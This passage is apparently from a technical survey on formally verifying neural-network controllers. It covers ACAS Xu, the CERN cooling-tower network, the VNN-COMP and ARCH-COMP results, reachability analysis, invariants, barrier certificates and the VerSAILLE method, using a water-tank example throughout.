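The best-known early test used a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Researchers built this version from 45 networks with 300 neurons each. Each network takes in five numbers that describe the situation of the aircraft and scores each of five turn advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

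Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks with Reluplex, a solver they introduced in the same 2017 paper. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to handle ReLUs, and splits a neuron into two cases only when necessary. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

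In 2025 three verifiers each settled all 186 combinations of network and property within the limit of 116 seconds per combination. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. A year later, the French verifier PyRAT took less than three seconds for each of the first 45 on the list. Faster computers and better algorithms have turned a research problem into a routine check. The properties concern only which advisory the network gives in a stated situation, so proving that two aircraft following the advisories will miss each other requires analysing the whole loop.

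### The cooling towers at CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has tried these methods on a controller intended for an industrial plant. The Large Hadron Collider relies on cooling towers in which hot water falls through rising air. A tower has three modes. In ventilation mode a fan drives the air, in showering mode the fan is off and the air rises naturally, and in bypass mode the water skips the spray nozzles. A model predictive controller can find the mode and fan speed that meet the temperature limits with the least energy. But it needs more memory and computing power than the plant's *programmable logic controllers* (PLCs), which are rugged industrial computers, can easily provide.

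Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, in *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code*, therefore studied a small network that approximates the predictive controller. It has four hidden layers of eight neurons each, reads three temperatures, and outputs a mode and a fan speed. The team checked six properties with three programs:

- **PLCverif** checks the PLC program itself, by exploring every way in which it could run.
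- **Z3** is a general SMT solver.
- **nnenum** is a specialised verifier for neural networks.

The table gives the times in seconds. A dash means that the program could not check the property.

| Question | PLCverif | Z3 | nnenum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the network select a given mode? (average) | 4,932 | 454 | under 1 | Inputs found |
| Can the fan speed fall in a given range? (average) | 6,162 | 1,741 | under 1 | Inputs found |
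| In ventilation mode, does the fan stay between 60% and 100%? | 2,469 | 1,049 | – | Counterexample |
| Does the network stay in ventilation mode when all temperatures rise? | 144 | 727 | under 1 | Counterexample |
| Does the arithmetic behind the choice of mode ever overflow? | 11 | – | – | No overflow found |
| Does the mode stay the same when the inputs change slightly? | 3,517 | 2,820 | – | Counterexample |

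For the first two questions, a counterexample is the desired result, because a mode that no input can trigger would probably be a design error. The last question must also have counterexamples, since any network that uses more than one mode has to switch somewhere. These show engineers where the boundaries between modes lie.

The third and fourth results are more serious. For some temperatures, the network selects ventilation mode but sets a fan speed outside the permitted range. The team entered the three temperatures from one such case into Siemens's PLC simulator, and the simulated controller produced the same error, which rules out a mistake in translating the network for the verifier. (The paper's text attributes this counterexample to nnenum, but its results table lists the property as one nnenum could not check.) The network can also leave ventilation mode when the temperature readings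 are higher, which is when the fan is most needed.

The fastest program, nnenum, was also the least flexible. The team had to convert the weights by hand and remove the final step that turns scores into a choice of mode. They also had to split the network in two because nnenum accepted only one output, so it could not check any property that involved both mode and fan speed. They tried α,β-CROWN too, but gave up because of compatibility and reproducibility problems. PLCverif was usually the slowest, but it could express all six properties and worked on the code that would actually run.

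The team then tried brute force. Limiting the temperatures to realistic ranges in steps of a tenth of a degree left 51 × 41 × 131 = 273,921 combinations. Testing them all took 288 seconds and checked every property at once, less time than Z3 needed for any single property. An exhaustive test is as conclusive as a proof for inputs on that grid, but it leaves out the values in between and soon becomes impractical as the grid grows. At the same speed, steps of a hundredth of a degree would take about three days. Adding two more sensors with 100 possible values each to the original grid would take about a month.

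Neither the three programs nor the exhaustive test checked whether the water stays within its temperature limits. The study treated the three temperatures as free inputs, with no equation for how the fan changes the next reading. A fan that runs too slowly may still cool the water on a cold day, and a network that passed all six checks could still let the water warm up over an hour. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues left the closed loop to future work and described the network as a preliminary version they did not intend to deploy. The later review by Fink and colleagues lists the cooling towers among CERN's uses of neural networks, but does not report that any version of the network controls a tower.

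### How far verifiers reach in 2026

VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, runs verifiers on rented cloud computers of equal cost, with a time limit for each query. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and no answer scores zero. The verifier α,β-CROWN won the last two editions. In the main track, it settled 2,575 of 2,699 queries in 2025 (95%) and 3,164 of 3,373 in 2026 (94%). The queries changed between the two years, so the small drop does not mean that verifiers got worse.

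These percentages make the tools look better than they are. Almost a third of the 2026 queries concern small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 weights, and α,β-CROWN settled every one. Without those queries, its success rate is 91%. The entrants also vote on which benchmarks belong in the main track. Results for individual benchmarks are more informative than the overall percentages.

| Network (2026) | Weights | Inputs | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
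|---|---|---|---|
| Camera-based controller for taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 | 60 of 60 |
| Power-grid planning | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 68 of 69 |
| Image classifier (Tiny ImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG-16 is about 1,800 times the size of the larger vision transformer, but α,β-CROWN settled all the VGG-16 queries and only 62% of the transformer queries. Some of the VGG-16 queries let just one pixel vary, so most neurons keep the same status throughout the box and need no splitting. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. Another benchmark isolates the effect of undecided neurons by using a program called ReluSplitter, which rewrites a network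 to have more of them while computing the same function. α,β-CROWN settled 78% of the queries in that benchmark in 2025, and all 120 in a new set the following year.

Special training can make a network easier to verify, but a verifier may still run out of time. Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method designed to make proofs succeed, and gave the verifier α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 queries. It ran out of time on 2,994. For one pair of networks, widening the layers raised the share of unfinished queries from 6.6% to 14.3%.

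Wrong answers are a bigger worry than missing ones, because someone may rely on a false proof. One 2025 benchmark contained 50 false claims, each with a deliberately hidden counterexample. α,β-CROWN, whose team had designed the benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came second overall that year, reported proofs of 12 of the claims, and CORA, a verifier from Munich, reported proofs of 18. In 2026 the organisers counted 58 wrong or unsupported answers from a later version of nnenum than the one used in the CERN study. Some disagreements come from rounding, since a counterexample found on one computer may not work on another. As a longer-term remedy, Kaulen and colleagues suggest requiring verifiers to output a proof that a separate program can check.

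The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. It settled 3,108 queries, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers. Evidently, writing a competitive verifier no longer takes years of specialist work. Independent checking of the proofs is therefore more important, because many more people can now produce a verifier than can tell whether it is sound.

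### The gap to large robot models

The organisers of VNN-COMP cite the vision-language-action models that now control some robots as a reason to work on verification, but none of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe is such a model. A robot model with a billion weights would be about seven times the size of VGG-16, but it would have more in common with the vision transformers, and about 13,000 times as many weights as the larger one. To make these transformers easier to verify, their makers cut them down to two or three layers and replaced one standard component.

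More computing power alone would not close the gap, because camera images have no convenient box like the tank's, which contains every possible level. Verifiers usually start from one picture and let each pixel vary slightly, by 1/255 of the brightness range for the vision transformers. Such a proof covers pictures almost identical to the original, but not the same room with a person standing somewhere else. The MetaRoom benchmark models actual camera movement in an indoor robotics setting. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of its 100 queries in 2026, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

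The taxiing controller in the table is instead verified together with a second network that generates runway pictures from four numbers: the aircraft's position, its heading, and two that represent changes in the surroundings. A verifier can then cover a wide range of positions with a box in only four dimensions. However, the proof applies only to pictures that the generator can produce, so someone still has to show that the real camera will never produce pictures that differ in important ways.

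## Proving the control loop safe over a fixed period

The 30-step claim about the tank was easy to prove because following the highest starting level was enough. This shortcut doesn't work for most plants. A drone's state has about twelve numbers, and the worst case may start from any combination of them. *Reachability analysis* handles such plants by following all the starting states at once.

The software first encloses the starting states in a set with a simple shape. It bounds the commands that the network can give anywhere in that set, then uses the plant model to bound where those commands can take the plant in one control period. These bounds form a new set, and the software repeats the calculation from there until it reaches the horizon. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the loop is safe up to the horizon.

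Each set is an *enclosure*, which contains the whole *reachable set* (all the states the plant can get into) and usually some states that it can't. Xie and Alanwar (2026) explain why the method is sound in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*. The first enclosure contains every starting state. As long as the calculation leaves out no possible successor at any step, each later enclosure contains every state the plant can be in at that step. If an enclosure touches an unsafe state, the plant may be unsafe or the enclosure may just be too large, so tools report the result as "unknown".

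### A false alarm in the tank

Suppose the tank starts anywhere between 1.00 m and 1.20 m and the valves are perfect. The simplest enclosure is an interval from the lowest level to the highest. At each step, a crude method finds the range of the command and adds it to the range of the level. A better method takes into account that the command depends on the level.

| Step | Ranges added separately (m) | Dependence tracked (m) |
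|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 to 1.20 | 1.00 to 1.20 |
| 1 | 1.10 to 1.30 | 1.10 to 1.30 |
| 2 | 1.20 to 1.40 | 1.20 to 1.40 |
| 3 | 1.25 to 1.50 | 1.30 to 1.45 |
| 4 | 1.25 to 1.60 | 1.40 to 1.475 |
| 5 | 1.20 to 1.70 | 1.45 to 1.49 |
| 9 | 1.00 to 2.10 | 1.496 to 1.50 |

The methods first give different results at the third step, when the level is between 1.20 m and 1.40 m and the command is between +0.05 m and +0.10 m. The crude method adds the highest level to the highest command and gets 1.50 m, although the network never commands +0.10 m at 1.40 m. From the fifth step on, the crude method allows for full draining at the bottom of the range and full filling at the top, so the range widens by 15 cm every 10 seconds. At the ninth step the top of the range passes the brim, although the real levels are by then within a few millimetres of the 1.5 m target.

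### What each shape keeps and loses

An interval, or a box when the state has several numbers, records only the lower and upper limits of each number. It is quick to compute but loses every link between the numbers and between one step and the next. The loss is worst when the plant's motion rotates the set of possible states. If a square of possible positions rotates by 45 degrees, the smallest upright square around it is 1.41 times as wide. If a new box is drawn around the rotated one after each turn, eight turns make the box 16 times as wide as the original square, even though the true set of positions is back where it started. Researchers call this the *wrapping effect*.

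A zonotope keeps the links that are straight lines. It consists of a centre plus several fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own unknown number between -1 and 1. For the tank, the starting levels are 1.1 + 0.1s, where s is one such number, and after two steps they are 1.3 + 0.1s. The network's rule bends at 1.3 m, so no single line describes it exactly here. But on levels from 1.20 m to 1.40 m, the command is always between 0.40 - 0.25x and 0.025 m above that. The next level is therefore

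1.3875 + 0.075s + 0.0125e,

where e is a new unknown that covers the bend. This gives a range from 1.30 m to 1.475 m, only 2.5 cm too high. At the following step the whole range lies on a straight part of the rule, and both terms halve. Because the same s appears in the level and the command, a high level can no longer coincide with a command meant for a low one.

A *Taylor model* also captures curvature. It describes the state by a polynomial, which may contain terms such as s², plus an interval that covers the remaining error. Only the polynomial records where each state came from, so the method works well only while the interval stays small. *Polynomial zonotopes* are related shapes that allow products of the unknown numbers.

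Taylor polynomials are most accurate near the centre of a set and can be very inaccurate near the edges of a wide one. Xie and Alanwar replaced them with Chebyshev polynomials, which spread the error more evenly over the set. They tested both on a standard problem, a cart with a rotating weight. With the published starting set, the results agreed to eight digits. When they enlarged that set, the Taylor version broke down at 76 times the original width and the Chebyshev version at 102 times. The choice of polynomial therefore matters mainly for large uncertainties or for controllers that switch sharply between modes.

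### Splitting the starting set

The crude interval method can also work if the software cuts the starting set into pieces, because the command varies little within a narrow range of levels. With four pieces of 5 cm each, the method gives a highest level of 1.88 m after nine steps, and the false alarm disappears, but it returns at the eleventh step. Near the target, each piece grows by half at every step, so proving all 30 steps this way would take more than 10,000 pieces.

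Cutting again at every step takes much less computation. If the software divides each enclosure into 1 cm pieces, calculates the next levels for each piece and joins the results, the upper bound never passes 1.51 m. No step needs more than about 20 pieces.

But the tank's state is a single number. At 20 pieces per number, a state with two numbers needs 400 pieces, one with six needs 64 million, and one with twelve needs about 4 × 10¹⁵. Even halving the range of each of twelve numbers just once makes 4,096 pieces. Tools are therefore built to split only where it helps, for example by halving a piece along its widest direction, and to use shapes that need less splitting.

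### The 2026 competition

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's annual comparison of tools for verifying neural networks in control loops. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. The controlled systems include a car that keeps its distance, several pendulums, a drone and a spacecraft. No network has more than 1,000 neurons or five hidden layers, so all are far smaller than the image classifiers that verifiers can handle in isolation. The periods checked range from 0.4 to 40 seconds.

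The table gives a selection of results. A dash means that the organisers list no result.

| Task | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps a safe distance | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Drone climbs to a set height | 33 s | 3,466 s | Unknown | – |
| Double pendulum (less robust network) | Unknown | 67 s | 825 s | – |
| Spacecraft docking | Unknown | – | Unknown | – |
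| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 412 s | 135 s | Not proved | – |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s | 33 s |

The drone is a quadrotor whose state consists of twelve numbers, six of them uncertain at the start. Its network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons and gives a new command every 0.1 seconds. It has to bring the drone to a height between 0.94 m and 1.06 m within five seconds and hold it there. This is a functional requirement rather than a safety one, but the calculation is the same. CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes, proved that the network meets it in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, which combines Taylor models with the bounding methods of α,β-CROWN, split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could neither prove nor disprove it for the full starting set, and succeeded only when its developers shrank each uncertain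 range to a hundredth of its width, which leaves a trillionth of the original volume.

However, CORA could not decide one of the double-pendulum tasks, which CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both proved by splitting the starting set. An engineer who gets "unknown" from one tool therefore has good reason to try another.

No tool has solved the docking task as stated. In this task, one spacecraft approaches another for 40 seconds and must obey a speed limit that falls as the distance shrinks. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the limit's curved formula, the only one of its kind in the competition. The starting set also leaves little margin. At its worst corner, the spacecraft is 99 m away and moving at 0.396 m/s, where the limit is 0.403 m/s, so an enclosure that overestimates the speed by 2% exceeds the limit. When the JuliaReach team halved the starting speeds, their tool proved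 the task in seven seconds.

Frequent commands also make the proof harder. A cart that balances a pole receives a new command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 in ten seconds, and the enclosure can grow with each one. CORA verified this task only after its developers reduced the starting ranges to 40% of their width. The longest period that any tool verified for a complete starting set was 20 seconds.

The organisers reused all 12 benchmarks from 2025, and the list of proved, refuted and undecided tasks hardly changed. JuliaReach became much faster, cutting one double-pendulum proof from 40 minutes to 14, but it still did not settle the hardest tasks.

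### When the verdict depends on an assumption

One benchmark uses VerticalCAS, a set of networks from the same family as ACAS Xu. Once a second, it advises a pilot whether to climb or descend. Another aircraft starts between 129 and 133 feet below, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten steps. This must hold whichever accelerations the pilot chooses from a short list. Because some tools cannot follow all these choices efficiently, the organisers also let them assume that the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration, or always the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

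For an aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, the two simplifications lead to opposite results. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved the aircraft safe with the middle response, but CORA and CROWN-Reach found a violation with the worst response.

Only a few feet separate the two cases. Suppose the network immediately tells the pilot not to descend. With the middle response, about 9.4 feet per second squared, the aircraft sinks another 27 feet before levelling off, which leaves 102 feet between it and the other aircraft. With the weakest permitted response, about 8.1, it sinks 31 feet, which leaves less than 98. Since the specification covers every permitted response, the system fails it. JuliaReach's proof is correct, but it applies only to pilots who always give the middle response, so someone who read only its result of "verified" could easily conclude, wrongly, that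 the system meets the specification.

Timing assumptions can also reverse the result. In the single-pendulum task, the network gives a command every 0.05 seconds. Three tools modelled this interval and proved the requirement. The fourth, immrax, can only represent a network that responds continuously, and under that assumption it found a starting position from which the pendulum enters the required range too late.

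The competition's tools mostly treat the plant as moving continuously and also enclose its states between samples. Many research papers instead replace the plant's equations with jumps from one sample to the next. This is easier, but the proof then covers only the sampled moments, and the jumps only approximate the real motion. A complete proof for the continuous plant must also bound the motion between samples and the approximation error.

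### Training a network to be easy to verify

The two robot-navigation tasks in the table have the same plant, requirement and network size. In both, a simulated robot must pass an obstacle and reach its goal in six seconds. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced one network by adjusting its weights based on outcomes from individual states. Training for the other used small sets of states, so the weights had to suit every state in the set.

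CORA took 412 seconds on the ordinary network, about 180 times as long as the 2.3 seconds it took on the robust one. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 640 pieces for the ordinary network but only 25 for the robust one. JuliaReach and immrax verified only the robust network. In this task, changing the training mattered more than most choices of tool.

A network can give good commands even when small changes in its input sharply change its output. This sensitivity makes enclosures grow, even when the actual runs stay close together. Training on sets discourages this sensitivity.

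In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) train the network to keep the enclosures small. Their program calculates how the size of each enclosure depends on the network's weights, so training can reduce it together with the ordinary tracking error. On a quadrotor and on a robot that pushes a T-shaped block, this made the enclosures much tighter but performance slightly worse.

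Their method also runs quickly on graphics processors. For six coupled drones with 72 numbers in their joint state, it computed enclosures for 100 steps, or two seconds of flight, in 0.2 seconds. In the position directions, these were on average 1.37 times as wide as the spread of 100,000 simulated runs. The method gains this speed by keeping only straight-line links and a limited amount of curvature, which works less well over long periods. When the researchers extended the quadrotor's horizon fivefold, 42% of the continuous-time calculations ended with infinitely large enclosures. Splitting the starting ranges of the drone's three tilt and heading angles lowered this to 24%. If a second network stands in for the plant's physics, as it can for the block, the guarantee applies only to that network, not to the real block.

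### Searching the whole loop, and working backwards

Branch and bound, the method behind the best verifiers for networks alone, now works on whole control loops. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues chain copies of the network and the plant model, one for each time step, into one long formula. Their program, CLIPPER, first bounds the states quickly with boxes. If these are too loose, it expresses later states in terms of the starting state and the disturbances, which recovers the dependencies between states that the boxes lose. It can then split a neuron, the starting set, or the state at an intermediate step. On two tasks, splitting at an intermediate step as well as at the start made the final enclosure 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume with the same number of pieces, but took 15% to 25% more computing time.

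On 12 tasks from the 2025 competition, converted to jumps between samples, CLIPPER solved ten and CORA eight. A task counted as solved if the program proved the requirement or, for the four tasks whose requirement is false, computed the enclosures to the end. CLIPPER was between 3.5 and 1,000 times faster than older programs that hand the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver. CORA was faster than CLIPPER on the navigation tasks and on a simple car, where the wrapping effect loosens the boxes that CLIPPER reports. Neither program could decide the quadrotor or docking tasks in this form, although CORA proved the continuous version of the quadrotor task in the 2026 competition.

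Backward analysis starts from the unsafe states and finds the earlier states that could lead to them. In the tank example, surges of up to 0.06 m per step can raise the level near the brim by 0.01 m per step despite the drain. Overflow is therefore possible within one step only from above 1.99 m, within two steps only from above 1.98 m, and so on, until the boundary reaches 1.60 m after 40 steps. Below 1.60 m the network drains less than 0.05 m per step, so the next step moves the boundary by 0.02 m, to 1.58 m. The starting level of 1.60 m is now above the boundary, which matches the earlier result that the tank overflows at the 41st step.

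The calculation is harder for larger networks, because many different inputs can produce the same command. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) start with a generous estimate of the earlier states and use each result to narrow the next calculation. For five steps of a simple car, their enclosures of these states had less than a fortieth of the volume of the previous method's. For a rotating aircraft, they had less than 1/2,900 of the volume. Both calculations took less time than with the previous method.

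The team then combined the two directions. For the car's 50 steps, they calculated 47 forwards from the start and three backwards from the unsafe states. The car is safe if the forward enclosures avoid the unsafe states and the last one also avoids the backward enclosures. This was up to seven times faster than calculating all 50 steps forwards. But a full check must also show that the car reaches its goal, and the separate backward calculation this needs reduces the speedup to a factor of two or three. On the easy cart task, the combination was slower than forward analysis alone. Backward analysis also needs more computation as the number of dimensions grows, so it only postpones that problem.

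### Controllers that see through a camera

All the networks so far read numbers such as level, speed or angle. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), a paper on verifying networks that locate points in images, observes that few studies of whole loops handle camera images directly. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) writes such a loop as

s(t+1) = f(s(t), C(P(s(t)))),

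where the camera P turns the plant's state s into a picture, and the network C turns the picture into a command. The plant model f is the same as before. The difficulty is P. A real camera takes one picture of one state, and nobody has a formula that gives all the pictures for a whole set of states.

The paper trains a substitute for the camera, much like the runway-picture generator in the taxiing benchmark, and analyses the loop with that. The substitute only has to produce pictures that the controller responds to as it would to the real ones, so it does not have to match every pixel. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) gives the substitute extra inputs, so that one state can produce many different pictures. It divides the starting set into cells, searches each cell for a failure by simulation, and also analyses the cells with enclosures,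 forwards and backwards. As with the runway pictures, the proof covers only what the substitute can produce.

Another approach assumes a limit on the vision system's error and leaves the images out of the proof. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) studies an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula uses those estimates to steer. The researchers measured the network's errors on simulated runway images and chose a bound that covers 99.68% of them. They then proved that an aircraft starting on the centreline stays on the runway for 20 seconds, even if the network makes the worst errors the bound allows.

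The remaining 0.32% matters because the aircraft takes many pictures. If it took one a second and the errors were independent, about 6% of 20-second runs would include an error outside the bound. The proof would not apply to those runs, though the aircraft might still stay on the runway. With a bound covering 99.7%, the original steering formula fails, but the researchers found other settings that pass.

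The same approach can handle errors that grow with time. When a lunar rover that navigates by camera is in the dark with its headlights off, the uncertainty in its position grows by an assumed 0.1 m per second in each direction. Lin and colleagues calculated how long the rover can drive without lights from each state before a collision becomes possible, and used the results to decide when the lights must come on.

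They used Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, which works backwards from the unsafe states and stores a safety value at every point of a grid. It avoids the wrapping effect because it doesn't have to enclose the reachable set in a simple shape. In a simplified rover test, a tool that did so produced unsafe regions 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as those from Hamilton-Jacobi analysis. But the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 101 points in each dimension, the aircraft's three variables need about a million grid points, and a quadrotor's twelve would need about 10²⁴.

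## Proving the control loop safe for unlimited time

The tank's controller takes about 3.2 million steps a year. Following the reachable set through all of them would take a lot of computing, but the bigger problem is accuracy. If every step made the enclosure a thousandth of a millimetre too wide and these errors added up, the enclosure would be more than 3 m wide after a year, in a tank that overflows at 2 m. Sirman and colleagues, who verified the vancomycin controller, also explain that errors compound from step to step, so these methods cannot give guarantees without a time limit.

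Sometimes checking a single step is enough to prove the loop safe for unlimited time. The 30-step claim about the tank, which spanned five minutes, covered starting levels from 1.00 m to 1.60 m and disturbances of up to 0.02 m either way. After one step, the level is between 1.08 m and 1.57 m. This range lies inside the starting range, so the level will stay within the starting range after every later step too, and the claim holds for ever.

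### Invariants

The range from 1.00 m to 1.60 m is an *invariant*, a set of states that the plant, once inside, never leaves. To prove a control loop safe with an invariant, an engineer has to show that:

- every starting state is in the set
- from every state in the set, every permitted disturbance leads to a next state that is also in the set
- the set contains no unsafe state.

Safety then follows by *induction*. The plant starts in the set, and whenever it is in the set at one step, it is still there at the next.

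The set of all safe states is often too large to be an invariant. With the delayed valves described earlier, for example, the invariant must limit the level plus the pending change, not just the level. *CESAR* (2023), a paper on designing safe controllers automatically, uses the term *controllable invariant* for a set of states from which some strategy keeps the plant safe forever. A dangerous action is then a command that can take the plant out of the largest controllable invariant.

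### Checking the tank's network once

With perfect valves that respond at once, the tank's largest controllable invariant contains every level up to 2.00 m. The next level is x + u, so a command keeps the tank in this set exactly when

u ≤ 2.00 - x.

Any controller that always obeys this rule keeps the level at or below 2.00 m for ever, whether it is a person, a PID controller or a neural network with a billion weights. A rule of this kind is called a *control envelope*. It specifies which commands are safe in each state, and the controller chooses among them.

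The remaining question is whether the network obeys the rule at every level from 0 m to 2 m. This concerns the network alone, so the plant's future no longer matters, and the straight-line bounds used earlier can answer it. The first neuron's output is at most 0.8 - 0.4x, and the second neuron's output is at least 0. Therefore

x + u ≤ x - 0.05 + (0.8 - 0.4x) - 0 = 0.75 + 0.6x.

This is largest at 2 m, where it equals 1.95. The network satisfies the rule with 5 cm to spare, so the tank never overflows from any starting level up to the brim. The proof needs no splitting, while the crude interval method needed more than 10,000 pieces to cover 30 steps from a much narrower range.

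The spare 5 cm is also the largest surge that the proof allows at every step. The proof fails for surges of 6 cm because the tank can then overflow.

### Barrier certificates and Lyapunov functions

When the state consists of several numbers, engineers usually describe an invariant with a function. A *barrier certificate* is a function B that assigns a number to every state and separates the states the plant can reach from the unsafe ones. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, give the following conditions, where g(x) is the state that follows x under the controller and λ is a fixed number from 0 to 1:

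- B(x) ≤ 0 for every starting state
- B(x) > 0 for every unsafe state
- B(g(x)) ≤ λB(x) for every other state, including the starting states.

If B(x) is zero or negative, λB(x) is too, and so is B at the next state. The states where B is zero or negative therefore form an invariant.

For the tank, B(x) = x - 2.00 works. With λ = 0, the condition on the next state is exactly the rule u ≤ 2.00 - x. A larger λ also limits how quickly the plant may approach danger. With λ = 0.5, the level may rise by at most half the remaining gap to the brim in one step, and the tank's network never raises it by more than a seventh of that gap.

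A *Lyapunov function* proves that the plant settles at a target. It resembles a store of energy that runs down over time. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, state the conditions for a target x* and a number κ greater than 0:

- V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 for every other state
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 - κ)V(x).

The conditions must hold throughout an invariant that contains the target. Otherwise the plant could wander into states where V no longer falls.

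For the tank, V can be the distance to the target, |x - 1.5|. Close to the target, each step halves this distance, so κ is 0.5 there. The distance shrinks by the smallest fraction when the tank is empty, where one step covers 0.10 m of the remaining 1.50 m. The conditions therefore hold from 0 m to 2 m with κ = 1/15, and the level settles at 1.5 m from any starting level in that range.

A controller that eventually settles can still be unsafe along the way. It might overshoot to 2.10 m and spill the contents before settling perfectly at 1.5 m.

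A constant disturbance prevents the tank from settling exactly at its target. Li and colleagues also handle this case. If each disturbance adds at most ν to V, then V can stay below a limit only if that limit is at least ν/κ. With disturbances of 0.02 m and κ = 0.5, the smallest such limit is 0.04 m, which agrees with the earlier finding that the level settles towards 1.54 m.

For plants that move continuously, the conditions restrict how fast B or V changes, instead of its value at the next step.

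### From a control envelope to a network check

The tank's envelope took one line of algebra. A car or an aircraft keeps moving between commands, so its envelope needs a proper proof. *Differential dynamic logic* is a formal language for such proofs. It describes a control loop as a program that can choose a command, test a condition, let the plant follow its differential equations for a while, and repeat. In this language, the formula [α]ψ means that ψ holds after every possible run of the program α. A typical safety claim is

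start → [(controller; plant)*] safe,

where the star means "repeat any number of times". The claim therefore has no time limit. Engineers construct the proof in KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for this logic.

Such a proof could not practically include the thousands of weights in a network. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, therefore prove the envelope without the network and then check the network against the envelope. Their method, VerSAILLE, has three steps:

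1. An engineer proves a control envelope safe in differential dynamic logic, or takes a proved one from the literature.
2. An existing tool called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that states which commands are allowed in each state.
3. A network verifier searches the invariant for a state in which the network's command breaks this formula. If there is none, the network inherits the envelope's guarantee for unlimited time.

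The study's main example is a car that follows another car moving at constant speed. Let p be the gap, v the speed at which the gap is closing, and B the strongest braking. The invariant requires p > 0 and p ≥ v²/(2B), which leaves enough room to brake. In the study's units, B is 100 and the car gets a new command at least every 0.1 seconds. With a gap of 5 and a closing speed of 25, the car needs 3.125 to brake, so it is inside the invariant. But if it coasts for 0.1 seconds, the gap shrinks to 2.5, and even full braking can no longer prevent a crash. The envelope therefore forbids coasting in this state, but it allows full braking everywhere in the invariant.

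Most network verifiers accept only linear formulas, so they cannot handle the term v² directly. The team's program, N3V, divides the inputs into regions and replaces each curve with straight-line bounds. It passes the resulting linear problems to nnenum, the fast verifier from the CERN study, and then tests every apparent counterexample against the exact formula. For one aircraft network, simply expanding the formula could have produced 39 trillion cases, but N3V grouped them carefully and needed only about 19,000 queries.

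Someone still has to find the envelope, though *CESAR* shows that software can construct some automatically. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) uses a language model to suggest simple strategies, which can be translated into formal constraints. A bad suggestion does no harm as long as a proof assistant has to accept the final proof.

### What VerSAILLE found

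A cruise-control network with 256 neurons chose unsafe commands for about 3% of its inputs. In one simulation, the car crashed after a wrong decision at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25. Researchers then trained the network further, starting about 13% of the runs in regions where the verification tool N3V had found mistakes. After two rounds of this, the network was safe except at gaps below 0.08, where a backup controller could brake instead.

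N3V checked the retrained network in 124 seconds. The team also tried four reachability tools on 0.009% of the same states. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds of driving, and the other three produced no verdict. This comparison excludes the work of proving the envelope, which engineers only have to do once.

The team also tested eight networks that tell pilots how to avoid another aircraft by climbing or descending. Each has 270 neurons and is used after a particular previous advisory. When the other aircraft flies level, the networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" are safe, but N3V found between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe inputs for each of the other six. In one case, the pilot is already climbing when the network advises a descent, and the aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. If the other aircraft is climbing or descending, even the two safe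 networks can give bad advice.

A third network steered a simulated Zeppelin around obstacles in gusty wind. It completed a test of 30,000 steps without a crash, but N3V showed that its commands were potentially unsafe for large parts of the input range. The test drew its gusts at random, and dangerous sequences of gusts were extremely rare. A test of 30,000 steps without a crash only supports a crash rate below about one in 10,000 steps.

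These networks are far smaller than the image classifiers that verifiers can handle, but the proofs cover the controller's whole working range, not just small changes to one input. The approach is still largely untested on process plants. *Provably Safe Neural Control of Cooling Towers*, a master's thesis proposal from KIT, would apply VerSAILLE to the CERN network whose closed loop nobody had verified. It is not yet known whether the method works unchanged on a plant that switches between modes.

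### An invariant for drug doses

Vancomycert, the vancomycin study, reaches unlimited time in a similar way but builds its proof from scratch. Its condition on a single dose is the tank's rule again, with concentration instead of level:

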